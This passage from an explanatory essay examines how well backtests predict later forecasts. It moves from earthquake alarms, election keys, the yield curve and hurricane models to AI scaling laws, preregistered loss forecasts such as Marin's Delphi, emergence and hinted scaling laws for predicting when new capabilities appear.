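In 2010, Jeremy Zechar and Jiancang Zhuang published a formal evaluation of the alarms that treated each one as a bet. If a simple model of normal earthquake activity gave the predicted earthquake a 10% chance, for example, a correct alarm would win nine points and a false one would lose one point. This scoring is fair to a method that often raises false alarms but sometimes catches an unlikely event. It also means one success can outweigh many failures.

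Years of real forecasts did not settle whether the method had skill, because the result depended on whether the two early successes counted. Zechar and Zhuang did not think the team had specified those alarms rigorously enough before the earthquakes happened. The method showed statistically significant skill with the two alarms included, but without them it did slightly worse than expected under the simple model.

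### The Keys to the White House

Keilis-Borok had earlier applied his techniques to politics. In 1981, he and the American historian Allan Lichtman published a method for forecasting US presidential elections. They treated a defeat for the party in power like an earthquake and looked for conditions that had distinguished its defeats from its victories between 1860 and 1980.

Lichtman developed this into a system of 13 true-or-false statements, or keys. One is that the economy is not in recession during the campaign, and another is that the candidate of the party in power is charismatic or a national hero. If six or more are false, the forecast is that the party will lose. The keys fit the popular vote in all 31 elections of that period, so they are a clear example of a spotless retrofitted backtest.

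Lichtman has used the Keys to the White House to forecast elections in advance since 1984, and they did well for a long time. Two of his forecasts before 2024 were awkward cases. In 2000, he forecast a win for Al Gore, who won only the popular vote, and in 2016 he forecast a win for Donald Trump, who won the presidency but not the popular vote. Lichtman counted both as successes. In 2024, he forecast that Kamala Harris would win, and she lost both the popular vote and the presidency.

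The keys were right in nine of the eleven elections from 1984 to 2024, whether we score them on the popular vote (wrong in 2016 and 2024) or on who became president (wrong in 2000 and 2024). They were right in ten only if we score 2000 on the popular vote and 2016 on who became president.

Nine out of eleven is respectable. Someone flipping a coin would do at least as well only 3% of the time, although several of these elections, such as 1984 and 1996, were easy to call. But the score is lower than the backtest suggested. By the rule of succession, 31 correct answers out of 31 give an expected hit rate of 97%, and a method that accurate would have only a 4% chance of making two or more errors in eleven elections. At a hit rate of 91%, the lowest that the backtest doesn't rule out, the chance would be 26%. The later record is therefore compatible with a good method whose backtest exaggerated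 its accuracy, and, as the calculations about election forecasts showed, getting a more precise estimate would take decades.

Lichtman also has to judge some keys himself. Whether the economy is in recession is largely a matter of record, but people can disagree about who is charismatic. When he judged these keys for elections before 1981, he already knew who had won.

### The yield curve

The yield curve, a much simpler signal, compares the interest rates on short-term and long-term government debt. Investors usually get a higher rate for lending for ten years than for three months. When the ten-year rate falls below the three-month rate, the curve is "inverted", which has often happened before a US recession. A plausible reason is that central banks tend to cut interest rates in recessions, so investors who expect one will accept a lower long-term rate today.

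Campbell Harvey, who later co-wrote the corrections for repeated testing discussed earlier, studied the signal in his 1986 doctoral dissertation. The signal had come before all four recessions in his data, and it then came before the next four, which began in 1990, 2001, 2007 and 2020. By his count, it came before eight out of eight recessions without a false alarm, half of them after he had published the idea.

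The count still depends on which version of the signal is used and whether it gets credit for predicting the 2020 recession. Some versions also inverted in 1966, before a slowdown that did not become a recession. A pandemic caused the 2020 recession, and investors could hardly have foreseen it when the curve inverted in 2019.

The curve inverted again in late 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years. In spring 2023, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York model based on the same two interest rates put the chance of a recession a year later at about 70%. But the US economy grew in both 2023 and 2024. In the earlier cases, the recession had started within about a year and a half of the inversion. A recession that started at the end of 2026 would come about four years after the inversion, so counting it as a successful forecast would require a much looser rule.

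Harvey himself had warned in January 2023 that the signal might be wrong this time. One of his reasons was that it had become famous, so companies could prepare for a recession early and avoid the worst of it.

One false alarm after eight successes should not be very surprising. Eight out of eight is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 69%, and the rule of succession gives a 10% chance that the next signal fails. Eight correct signals out of nine is still a good record, but it was a mistake to treat the first eight as proof that an inversion always leads to recession.

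### Hurricane tracks

In AI hurricane forecasting, strong results on past data carried over to the future. In June 2025, Google DeepMind released an experimental model that predicts the paths and strength of tropical storms, trained on decades of global weather records and data on nearly 5,000 past storms. DeepMind tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024, which were not in the training data. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were on average 140 km more accurate than those of a leading model that calculates the weather from the laws of physics.

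The US National Hurricane Center began using the model that summer. In preliminary figures for the 2025 Atlantic season, it had the smallest track errors of any single model. In September 2026, Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that it was also beating the centre's official track forecasts that season, by up to 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones.

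A season has only a dozen or so storms, and errors in successive forecasts of the same storm are not independent. But forecasters can measure every error in kilometres and compare it with other models' errors for the same storm, and they know within days whether a forecast was right.

Predicting a storm's path differs from predicting a capability jump. Hurricanes may be uncommon in any one place, but the model was trained on thousands of them, and new storms follow the same physics as old ones. The model's success is evidence that held-out tests work well under those conditions, but not that they work for events with few or no precedents.

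### Why some records held up better

The table compares the five cases on three features that could explain how well a backtest predicts later performance.

| Method | Past events | Freedom to adjust it | Knowledge of the mechanism | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkfield | 6 earthquakes | One earthquake left out | A clear physical model, but too simple | At least 11 years late |
| Reverse tracing of precursors | Few large earthquakes | Many patterns and settings | Weak | Depends on two disputed alarms |
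| Keys to the White House | 31 elections | Choice of keys, and judgement in applying them | Plausible but loose | 9 out of 11 |
| Yield curve | 4 recessions in the original study | Little, apart from the choice of interest rates and dates | Plausible, but may change over time | 4 successes, then a false alarm |
| AI hurricane tracks | Thousands of storms | A great deal in training, but tested on separate years | Well-understood physics, though the model learns from data | Strong in two seasons |

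Five hand-picked cases can't separate these influences, but they are evidence against some simple explanations. Freedom to adjust a method isn't always harmful. The hurricane model has far more adjustable numbers than any of the others, but its developers had enough storms to fit them and still set aside two years for testing. Bakun and Lindh's line had only two adjustable numbers, and the decision to drop one earthquake harmed the forecast more than either of them did.

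A plausible mechanism isn't enough either. The Parkfield forecasters could explain why the fault should break regularly, and their explanation made it easier to dismiss the one earthquake that didn't fit. A mechanism is more reassuring when people have tested it separately, as physicists have tested the laws that govern the atmosphere. It adds little if the only evidence for it is the same handful of events that the forecast is based on.

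The number of events seems the most useful of the three guides. When there were few events, a single error or a dispute over two alarms could change the verdict on a method. The yield curve shows that this can happen even to a simple method that has made several genuine forecasts. A forecaster who has seen ten AI models and two capability jumps is much closer to the position of the Parkfield forecasters than to that of the hurricane modellers.

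### Famous failures are a selected sample

These cases are not a fair sample of forecasts either. People remember Parkfield because an official council had approved the forecast and scientists had spent years waiting for the earthquake. The keys and the yield curve became famous through long runs of success, which made their failures newsworthy. Less prominent forecasts rarely get the same attention, whether they succeed or fail.

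Suppose 100 independent methods each have a true hit rate of 90%. After eight forecasts, about 43 of them will still have spotless records, and about four of those 43 will miss the ninth. If journalists write only about those four, readers could easily conclude that methods with spotless records usually fail on their next forecast, even though the other 39 or so succeeded.

The finance studies reduce this problem by following whole groups of methods, including unremarkable ones. They don't remove it, because banks choose which strategies to launch and journals choose which predictors to publish. Liu could not observe the strategies that institutions proposed but never launched, and he thinks the gap between backtests and later results would be larger if he could. Measuring how often spotless backtests of rare events mislead people would require a similar list of forecasting methods, drawn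 up before the outcomes were known, because failures or successes selected afterwards can't show that rate.

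## How well do scaling laws predict a larger training run?

Some AI developers record their forecasts before they know the outcomes. At least one, the open project Marin, publishes the loss it expects from a large model before training it. The forecasts come from scaling laws, and so far they have been much more accurate than those from most of the methods in the last section.

### The formula

The power law introduced earlier relates loss to computing power alone. Developers often use a fuller version that separates the size of the model from the amount of training data:

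L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The term a/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and b/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. These terms shrink as N and D grow. The remaining term, e, is the irreducible loss, which even an infinitely large model with unlimited data would have, because nobody can predict every next word of a text.

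Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the computing power is C ≈ 6ND. A developer can use this to fit the formula and extend it:

1. She chooses several small compute budgets and trains models of different sizes at each one, giving the smaller models more data so that 6ND stays the same.
2. She finds the values of e, a, b, α and β that bring the formula closest to the final losses.
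3. She checks the formula on somewhat larger runs that she left out of the fitting.
4. She puts in the N and D of the large run she is planning.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known values in 2022: e = 1.69, a = 406.4, α = 0.34, b = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these values, raising the compute 300-fold to 10^23 FLOP lowers the predicted loss from about 2.45 to 2.01, if the developer splits the compute optimally between model size and data.

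The floor e makes a big difference to long-range forecasts. Suppose the true floor is 1.70, and three runs of 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP end with losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19. A power law without a floor fits all three to within 1%. But at 10^24 FLOP, 100 times the largest of these runs, it predicts a loss of 1.77, which is 9% below the true value of 1.94. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool for exploring such fits, offers versions with and without a floor and warns that the one without predicts too low a loss at very large scales. The tool fits its curves to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and uses the runs at 10^21 and 10^22 to check them.

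### Forecasts fixed in advance

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with the same methods and 10,000 times less computing power. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any results from the run.

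OpenAI showed the close match on a graph but gave no error figure and did not disclose how much computing power training GPT-4 took. It also announced the prediction only after it had come true, so outsiders have to trust that OpenAI made the prediction in advance and made no others that failed.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. For each group, it extrapolated a power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered these forecasts before training finished. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was close, and reported that the other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected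 on the easiest problems.

In the same report, OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they got larger on a task called "hindsight neglect", but GPT-4 got nearly every question right. The task tests whether a model judges a bet by the odds at the time or by how it turned out. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have wrongly expected a worse score from GPT-4, even though its loss was as predicted.

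Marin's forecasts are easier to check because the project works in public. Its Delphi suite is a family of language models trained with a single recipe, on budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of these models, the team preregistered a forecast for the largest, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. That run used 300 times as much compute as the forecast was based on, and its final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast.

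A percentage error in the loss can sound more impressive than it is because of the floor. With Hoffmann's numbers, a forecaster who expected no improvement from a 300-fold increase in computing power, to 10^23 FLOP, would predict a loss about 22% too high. An error of 0.2% is about 1% of the improvement she missed, so Delphi's result is still excellent. An error of 1% would be about 5% of the improvement, like misjudging the computing power by a factor of 1.5.

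Marin next switched to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 16 billion of 129 billion. Training again took about 10^23 FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team preregistered a loss of 2.252 and that the final loss was lower. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1% of the forecast, so the final loss must have been between about 2.23 and 2.25. A lower loss than forecast means a better model than expected, but it is still a forecasting error. A developer could make sure her models beat their forecasts by setting the forecasts a little high.

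*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that a third model, Snowball, with 67 billion parameters, also finished within 1% of its target. In August 2026 Marin began a much larger run, of 535 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, which it completed on 5 November. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) explains that the public forecast for this model came from runs 300 times smaller. The team planned to keep improving the model during training, so it treated the forecast as the minimum performance to expect. If the loss is lower than forecast, it is therefore hard to tell whether the improvements worked or the scaling law was too pessimistic from the start.

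### A good fit that gave bad advice

Developers also use scaling laws to decide how to divide computing power between model size and data. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes this decision as the core of the subject. One of the most influential scaling laws was badly wrong about the right division.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss follows power laws, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. For a 10-fold increase in compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times larger, with only 1.9 times as much data. The law still forecast loss well when OpenAI trained GPT-3 later that year, as the loss stayed close to the expected curve for another two orders of magnitude.

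Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2022. They found that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so a 10-fold increase in compute should go towards a model 3.2 times larger with 3.2 times as much data. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and had almost five times as much data, and it performed better across a wide range of tests. Their formula shows where the gain came from:

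| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, including the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

The totals differ by less than 3%, although Gopher is four times larger. This helps to explain how Kaplan's law could fit so well and still give bad advice. Near the best division of compute, a developer can make the model much too large and barely see the difference in the loss. The best division itself depends on the exponents:

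N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

A modest error in α or β greatly changes the recommended balance between model size and training data when a developer extrapolates over several orders of magnitude. OpenAI couldn't have detected the mistake from GPT-3 either, because it had no model trained with similar compute but a different balance to compare it with.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the way Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes as it learns) during training. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues found that this was not essential to explaining it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work as tracing the discrepancy to how the teams counted parameters, how long they took to raise the learning rate at the start, and whether they tuned the settings separately for each size of model.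 These choices affect small models most, so they changed the slope of the curve that Kaplan's team extended to large ones.

Hoffmann's own numbers needed correcting too. His team had used three methods to find the best balance between model size and training data, and the formula came from the third. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published graphs and found that the formula did not fit it well. They also calculated that margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected formula still supports growing model size and data at about the same rate, but its floor on loss is 1.82 instead of 1.69. For Chinchilla itself, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 and the original gives 1.94, and the gap grows as the formulas are extended to larger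 training runs.

### How much tuning a scaling law needs

Before training a model, developers choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. A scaling law is supposed to describe the best model at each size, so a small model with badly chosen hyperparameters puts a misleading point on the curve.

Lourie and colleagues measured how the accuracy of a scaling law depends on the number of hyperparameter combinations tried at each model size. They fitted scaling laws to very small models, with 4 to 34 million parameters, and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They tried many combinations at each size, then checked what they would have found with fewer. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.

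They also found that small models are harder to tune. Only 7.9% of the combinations they sampled for the 4-million-parameter model came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model of 134 million. From these shares we can calculate the chance that a random search misses all the good combinations:

| Combinations tried per size | Scaling law found | Chance of missing, 4 million parameters | Chance of missing, 134 million parameters |
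|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None visible | 72% | 27% |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate | 27% | 0.5% |
| 64 | Clear, but weak at extrapolating | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 256 | Accurate | Almost zero | Almost zero |

With few tries, the smallest models will usually look worse than they are while larger ones will look about right, so the fitted curve will be too steep. The table also shows that coming within 0.1 bits is too loose a standard, since 64 tries nearly always achieve it and the resulting law still extrapolates poorly.

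Lourie and colleagues are optimistic about small experiments because a developer can run so many of them. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. When they fitted the formula to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out. This was mostly because the estimates of the floor varied so much, since small models are too far above the floor to show where it is.

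The assumption about the floor can change which design a developer chooses. Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of arranging a language model's layers, known as pre-norm and post-norm. Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. The formula predicted that post-norm would overtake it at some larger size if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. They preferred pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune and partly because they trusted the curves most close to the sizes they had tested.

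Other researchers are more pessimistic about small models. In *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer surveyed over 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted power laws. Most left out details needed to reproduce the result, even though researchers have many options for which equation to fit, how to fit it and how to train the models. The survey found that laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues think poor tuning explains this, and their experiment is good evidence for it. But their largest test model took only about 60 times the compute of the largest one they fitted, so their results don't show whether such small models can reliably predict one that is thousands of times larger.

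### Why a backtest counts for more here

Despite these problems, a good backtest of a loss forecast deserves much more weight than ten correct answers about capability jumps, partly because it can draw on far more data. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes a project that collected 485 trained models, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them, and compared the predictions with the losses of large models. Capability jumps are too rare for a test like this. A developer with hundreds of cheap runs can also set some aside for testing and still have plenty to fit.

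Loss is also a smooth quantity, so a close forecast of it is strong evidence, as is a close forecast of the margin of victory in an election. Suppose a rival forecaster could predict only that the loss would be within 5% of some value, with every figure in that range equally likely. Her forecast would give a 4% chance that the loss lands within 0.2% of that value. One result as good as Delphi's could therefore favour a reliable scaling law over her forecast by up to 25 to 1, whereas a single correct yes-or-no answer can favour a perfect method over coin flipping by only 2 to 1.

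The forecasts work best when the developer keeps the recipe the same. Hall recalls that Marin chose the settings for an earlier 32-billion-parameter model largely by guesswork, then had to change its design midway after sudden rises in the loss. In one test Dial describes, raising a single learning rate by just 20% increased the largest spike in one measure of training stability from about 6 times its typical value to about 60 times. The team kept the 535-billion-parameter model close to its earlier designs because it had evidence that those were stable. Marin's record therefore comes from runs that the team designed to be predictable, and it would be a mistake to expect the same accuracy from a company trying a new kind of model.

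Most importantly, developers have tested the method on runs whose outcomes they didn't yet know, but the record is short. Counting GPT-4, Delphi, the 129-billion-parameter model and Snowball as four successes out of four would give a lower bound of only 47% on the hit rate, and three of the four came from the same team. The case for scaling laws depends much more on how small the errors were, and on the hundreds of smaller runs that follow the same curve.

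All of this evidence is about average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that loss can fall smoothly while a model's scores on individual tasks level off or get worse.

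## Can scaling laws predict when a new capability appears?

Marin's forecast for the largest Delphi model came within 0.2% of the final loss, but the model's abilities were much harder to forecast. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard scaling law to the smaller Delphi models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The largest model solved 25.9% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than the scaling law predicted, even though the fit included models trained with a tenth of the largest model's compute.

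### How steady progress can look like a jump

A model's loss is an average over all the words in a text, and only a few of those words depend on any one ability. If a model learned to multiply, its loss might barely change. Hu and colleagues argue that this averaging hides information a forecaster could use.

Steady progress can also look sudden when a task has many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the whole task with probability p^10.

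| Accuracy per step | Whole tasks completed | Chance of no successes in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 35% | Almost zero |

Increasing the accuracy per step from 50% to 90% raises the rate of full success from 0.1% to 35%. If a forecaster gave 100 tasks to each of five models across this range, each 10 points more accurate per step than the last, she would probably see no successes from the first and quite possibly none from the second. Successes would then rise rapidly, even though accuracy per step had improved steadily.

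A forecaster could test each step of a ten-step task separately and extend the trend in per-step accuracy, but small errors in that forecast become large errors in the predicted completion rate. If she forecasts 90% accuracy per step, she should expect the model to complete 35% of tasks. If its real accuracy is 85%, it will complete only 20%, and at 95% it will complete 60%.

### The dispute over emergence

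In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of emergent capabilities, including three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication and unscrambling words. They argued that nobody could predict these capabilities by simply extrapolating from the results of smaller models, which scored near chance.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. A test that demands an exact match gives a model no credit for getting three digits of a four-digit product right. When the three researchers used metrics that changed continuously as the models improved, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

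Testing too few models can create the same impression. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that a smooth but steep curve can look like a break if only five models cover several orders of magnitude in size.

Schaeffer's team explained many past jumps well, but their explanation is less helpful for forecasting new ones because they already knew which tasks had shown jumps. A forecaster has to choose a metric before the large model exists, and then work out what partial progress implies for full success, which is often all that people care about. For example, a cyberattack that needs ten steps will usually fail if the attacker gets only nine right.

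### The luck of the random seed

Some capability jumps still appear under better metrics. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) traced them to the random seed, a number that sets a model's starting values and often the order of its training data. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

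Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 different seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums fairly well and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models generally grew gradually with size. But for a single seed, performance could either rise smoothly or jump suddenly as size increased, depending on which group each model landed in.

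They then replaced the exact-match score with a continuous one based on the model's largest loss on any single token of the answer, and the two groups remained.

Highly successful models did appear abruptly, when the networks reached three layers, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. Most models didn't reach that level of success until the networks were larger, so a researcher who trained only one model per size could easily have overestimated the minimum.

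Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two existing models and randomly reset their final layers. They retrained each one 80 times on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, the copies of the smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, split into two groups. One group scored near 0%, mostly because those copies hadn't learned to answer in the right format, while the other scored at least 25%, the result expected from guessing. All 80 copies of the larger model, which was three times the size, scored around 25% or more. The split didn't appear in the retrained models' losses on ordinary training text, which formed a single smooth cluster.

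This experiment tests how models learn an answer format more than how they acquire knowledge, and it resets a model's last layers instead of training the model from scratch. It is unclear whether the largest models vary as much, because developers can rarely afford to train one twice.

If they do, even a perfect forecaster could give only a probability. Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 31% chance of seeing the first three all fail. The fourth would then probably succeed, and she would report a jump at that size. If she trained ten models of each size, she would probably see at least one succeed at the smallest size.

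### How many abilities follow a predictable trend?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined an earlier study that tested models on 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if accuracy closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the other 28, accuracy jumped, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or fell as loss improved.

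Small changes in the set-up also altered the trends. For example, the researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering task called CoQA. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on computer code, even though the models and their answers were the same.

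Lourie and his co-authors also compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy changed direction in one team's results and followed a clean trend in the other's. The teams' setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, one team's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, and Lourie and his co-authors required a straight-line fit, so it isn't the share of all abilities that people can forecast. An S-shaped curve might fit some of the tasks they classed as jumps, but such a curve is hard to extend from its flat lower end.

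Loss is more informative when developers keep the training data the same. In the later study of small experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on another team's finding that models with the same training data and loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. A developer can use this finding to compare two designs, but not to predict which abilities will come with a loss that no model has yet reached.

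### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They argue that going from compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy adds up the errors of both steps, so they predict accuracy directly from compute:

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Q is accuracy rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. For example, if α is 0.2 and a model scores 10%, then models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much compute should score about 23%, 40% and 56%. Models with a tenth and a hundredth as much should score about 2.6% and 0.3%.

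They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions (0.5 points), and largest on GSM8K (5.6 points). A more flexible formula with a bend in the curve had an average error of 2.5 points.

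These results are consistent with the 39% figure. Krajewski and colleagues used the same training recipe throughout and kept the ratio of data to model size fixed. They also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit, because those scores were too noisy. The law therefore works for abilities already visible in smaller models, but it can't be fitted to an emergent capability until that capability has begun to appear. Extending a curve by a factor of 6.7 is also much easier than extending it by a factor of 300, as Marin did for Delphi's loss.

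Hu and colleagues used a neural network rather than a formula to predict how accuracy will develop, and trained it on the records of publicly available models. On 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped law. It also worked on types of model and tasks that weren't in its training data.

### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem and colleagues tackle the case that Krajewski's team left out, in which all the small models score close to zero. Their solution is to make the test easier:

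1. They take a benchmark with a worked solution for every problem.
2. They create easier versions by giving the model part of the solution. They can show it the beginning of the solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. The hint level H is the fraction they reveal, so H = 0 is the original test.
3. They test the small models at many hint levels.
4. They fit one formula to all the scores, with both compute and hint level as inputs.
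5. They put in the large model's compute and set H to zero.

In a third kind of hint, a stronger "teacher" model helps choose each token of the answer. The teacher has access to the worked solution, and H controls the teacher's influence.

The formula for step 4 is

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A and B are the top and bottom of the curve for accuracy, F is the floor where scores stay before the ability appears, and the βs set the position and steepness of the curve.

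The important assumption is that hints and compute are interchangeable at a fixed rate. If revealing half of each solution helps a model as much as 100 times more compute, a 10^21 FLOP model with that hint should score about the same as a 10^23 FLOP model without it. On GSM8K, Delphi models without hints stayed near the floor until 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of each solution revealed, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%, so there was a trend to extrapolate.

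An easier test is useful only if it helps distinguish models that are close to solving the problems from models that are nowhere near. Giving models a partial solution can do this, because it helps only the models that can use it. If the researchers instead gave the correct answer half the time, every model with no ability of its own would score 50%, whether or not it was close to solving the problems.

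Van Adrichem and colleagues used a teacher and fitted the hinted law to Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the target's compute. Their forecast of the target's GSM8K score was within 3 points, while a standard law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. When they used only partial solutions as hints, the median error across all the model families and benchmarks they evaluated was 4.3 points for hinted laws and 21 for standard ones.

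The standard law was a weak baseline because near-zero scores barely constrain a curve fitted to them. In one case it predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%. Always predicting zero is a tougher baseline, and it would have missed by between 11 and 26 points for the largest models in four of the families. So the standard law was hardly better than assuming the ability would never appear, and the hinted law was much better than both.

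The random seeds used in training also affected these forecasts. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the scores of three Delphi models with different seeds at every size except the largest. They repeated the teacher-based forecast with nine different sets of small models, and the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when they used only one seed per size.

### Which cases did the test include?

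The choice of cases makes the results look somewhat more conclusive than they are. The main results cover five combinations of model family and benchmark:

| Model family | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Delphi | GSM8K |
| Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 | AIME, a maths competition for strong school students |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions from many subjects |

Van Adrichem and colleagues set aside combinations in which every model scored zero, because they considered those forecasts trivial, and combinations in which every model already scored above zero. A forecaster couldn't apply this filter in advance, because she wouldn't know the largest model's score. The filter also tends to remove cases in which no new ability appears, which are the only cases that can reveal false alarms. For example, an appendix includes the results for Qwen2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, where all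 six models scored between 2% and just over 3%, with no steady improvement from the smallest to the largest.

All the target models also existed before the study. The researchers kept the large models' scores out of each fit, but they chose the formula after looking at how models of every size responded to hints, so the backtest is partly retrofitted. The small average error over nine sets of Delphi models shows that the 3-point result wasn't one lucky fit. The study doesn't include a hinted forecast published before the target model was trained.

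The best result also depended on a teacher that could already solve the problems. Without such a teacher, Delphi forecasts extended beyond ten times the compute were far too low with one kind of partial solution and far too high with the other. They did well only when averaged. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger teacher to use. It also needs worked solutions, which may not exist for a task that no AI system or person has completed.

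### Laws fitted across published models

Most developers release only three to five sizes of a model, too few for a reliable curve. Ruan and colleagues got around this by combining 77 published models from 21 families. Some families get much more ability from the same compute than others, so the researchers replaced compute with scores on eight standard benchmarks. They found that three weighted combinations of these scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. They then predicted accuracy on a harder task with

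accuracy = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b)

where the S values are a model's three combined scores and the other numbers come from the fit.

They fitted this to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones, on four of the tasks that Wei's team had called emergent. They publicly registered their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released in the meantime, including Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models of the time. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

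| Task | Test models available in May 2024 | With the later models in the test | Law based on compute, with the later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 13 | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 11 | 10 | 35 |

The formulas held up well, with slightly larger errors on two tasks and slightly smaller ones on the other two. Registering them in advance was worthwhile because the results depended so heavily on the number of combined scores used. For subtraction on the older test models, the typical error was 13 points with three combined scores, 22 with four, and 60 with one or two. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because it gave the best predictions, so a sceptic could have attributed the original backtest to a lucky choice, but not the results on models released after the formulas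 were registered.

However, these forecasts can't be used to predict when a new capability will appear, which is what people usually want to know. The formula requires the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so somebody has to train and test the model first. In May 2024, a forecaster could have predicted how well a model with certain scores would multiply, but not when such a model would arrive or how much compute it would take. A company can still use the method to decide whether to run an expensive test.

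### What can a given amount of compute achieve?

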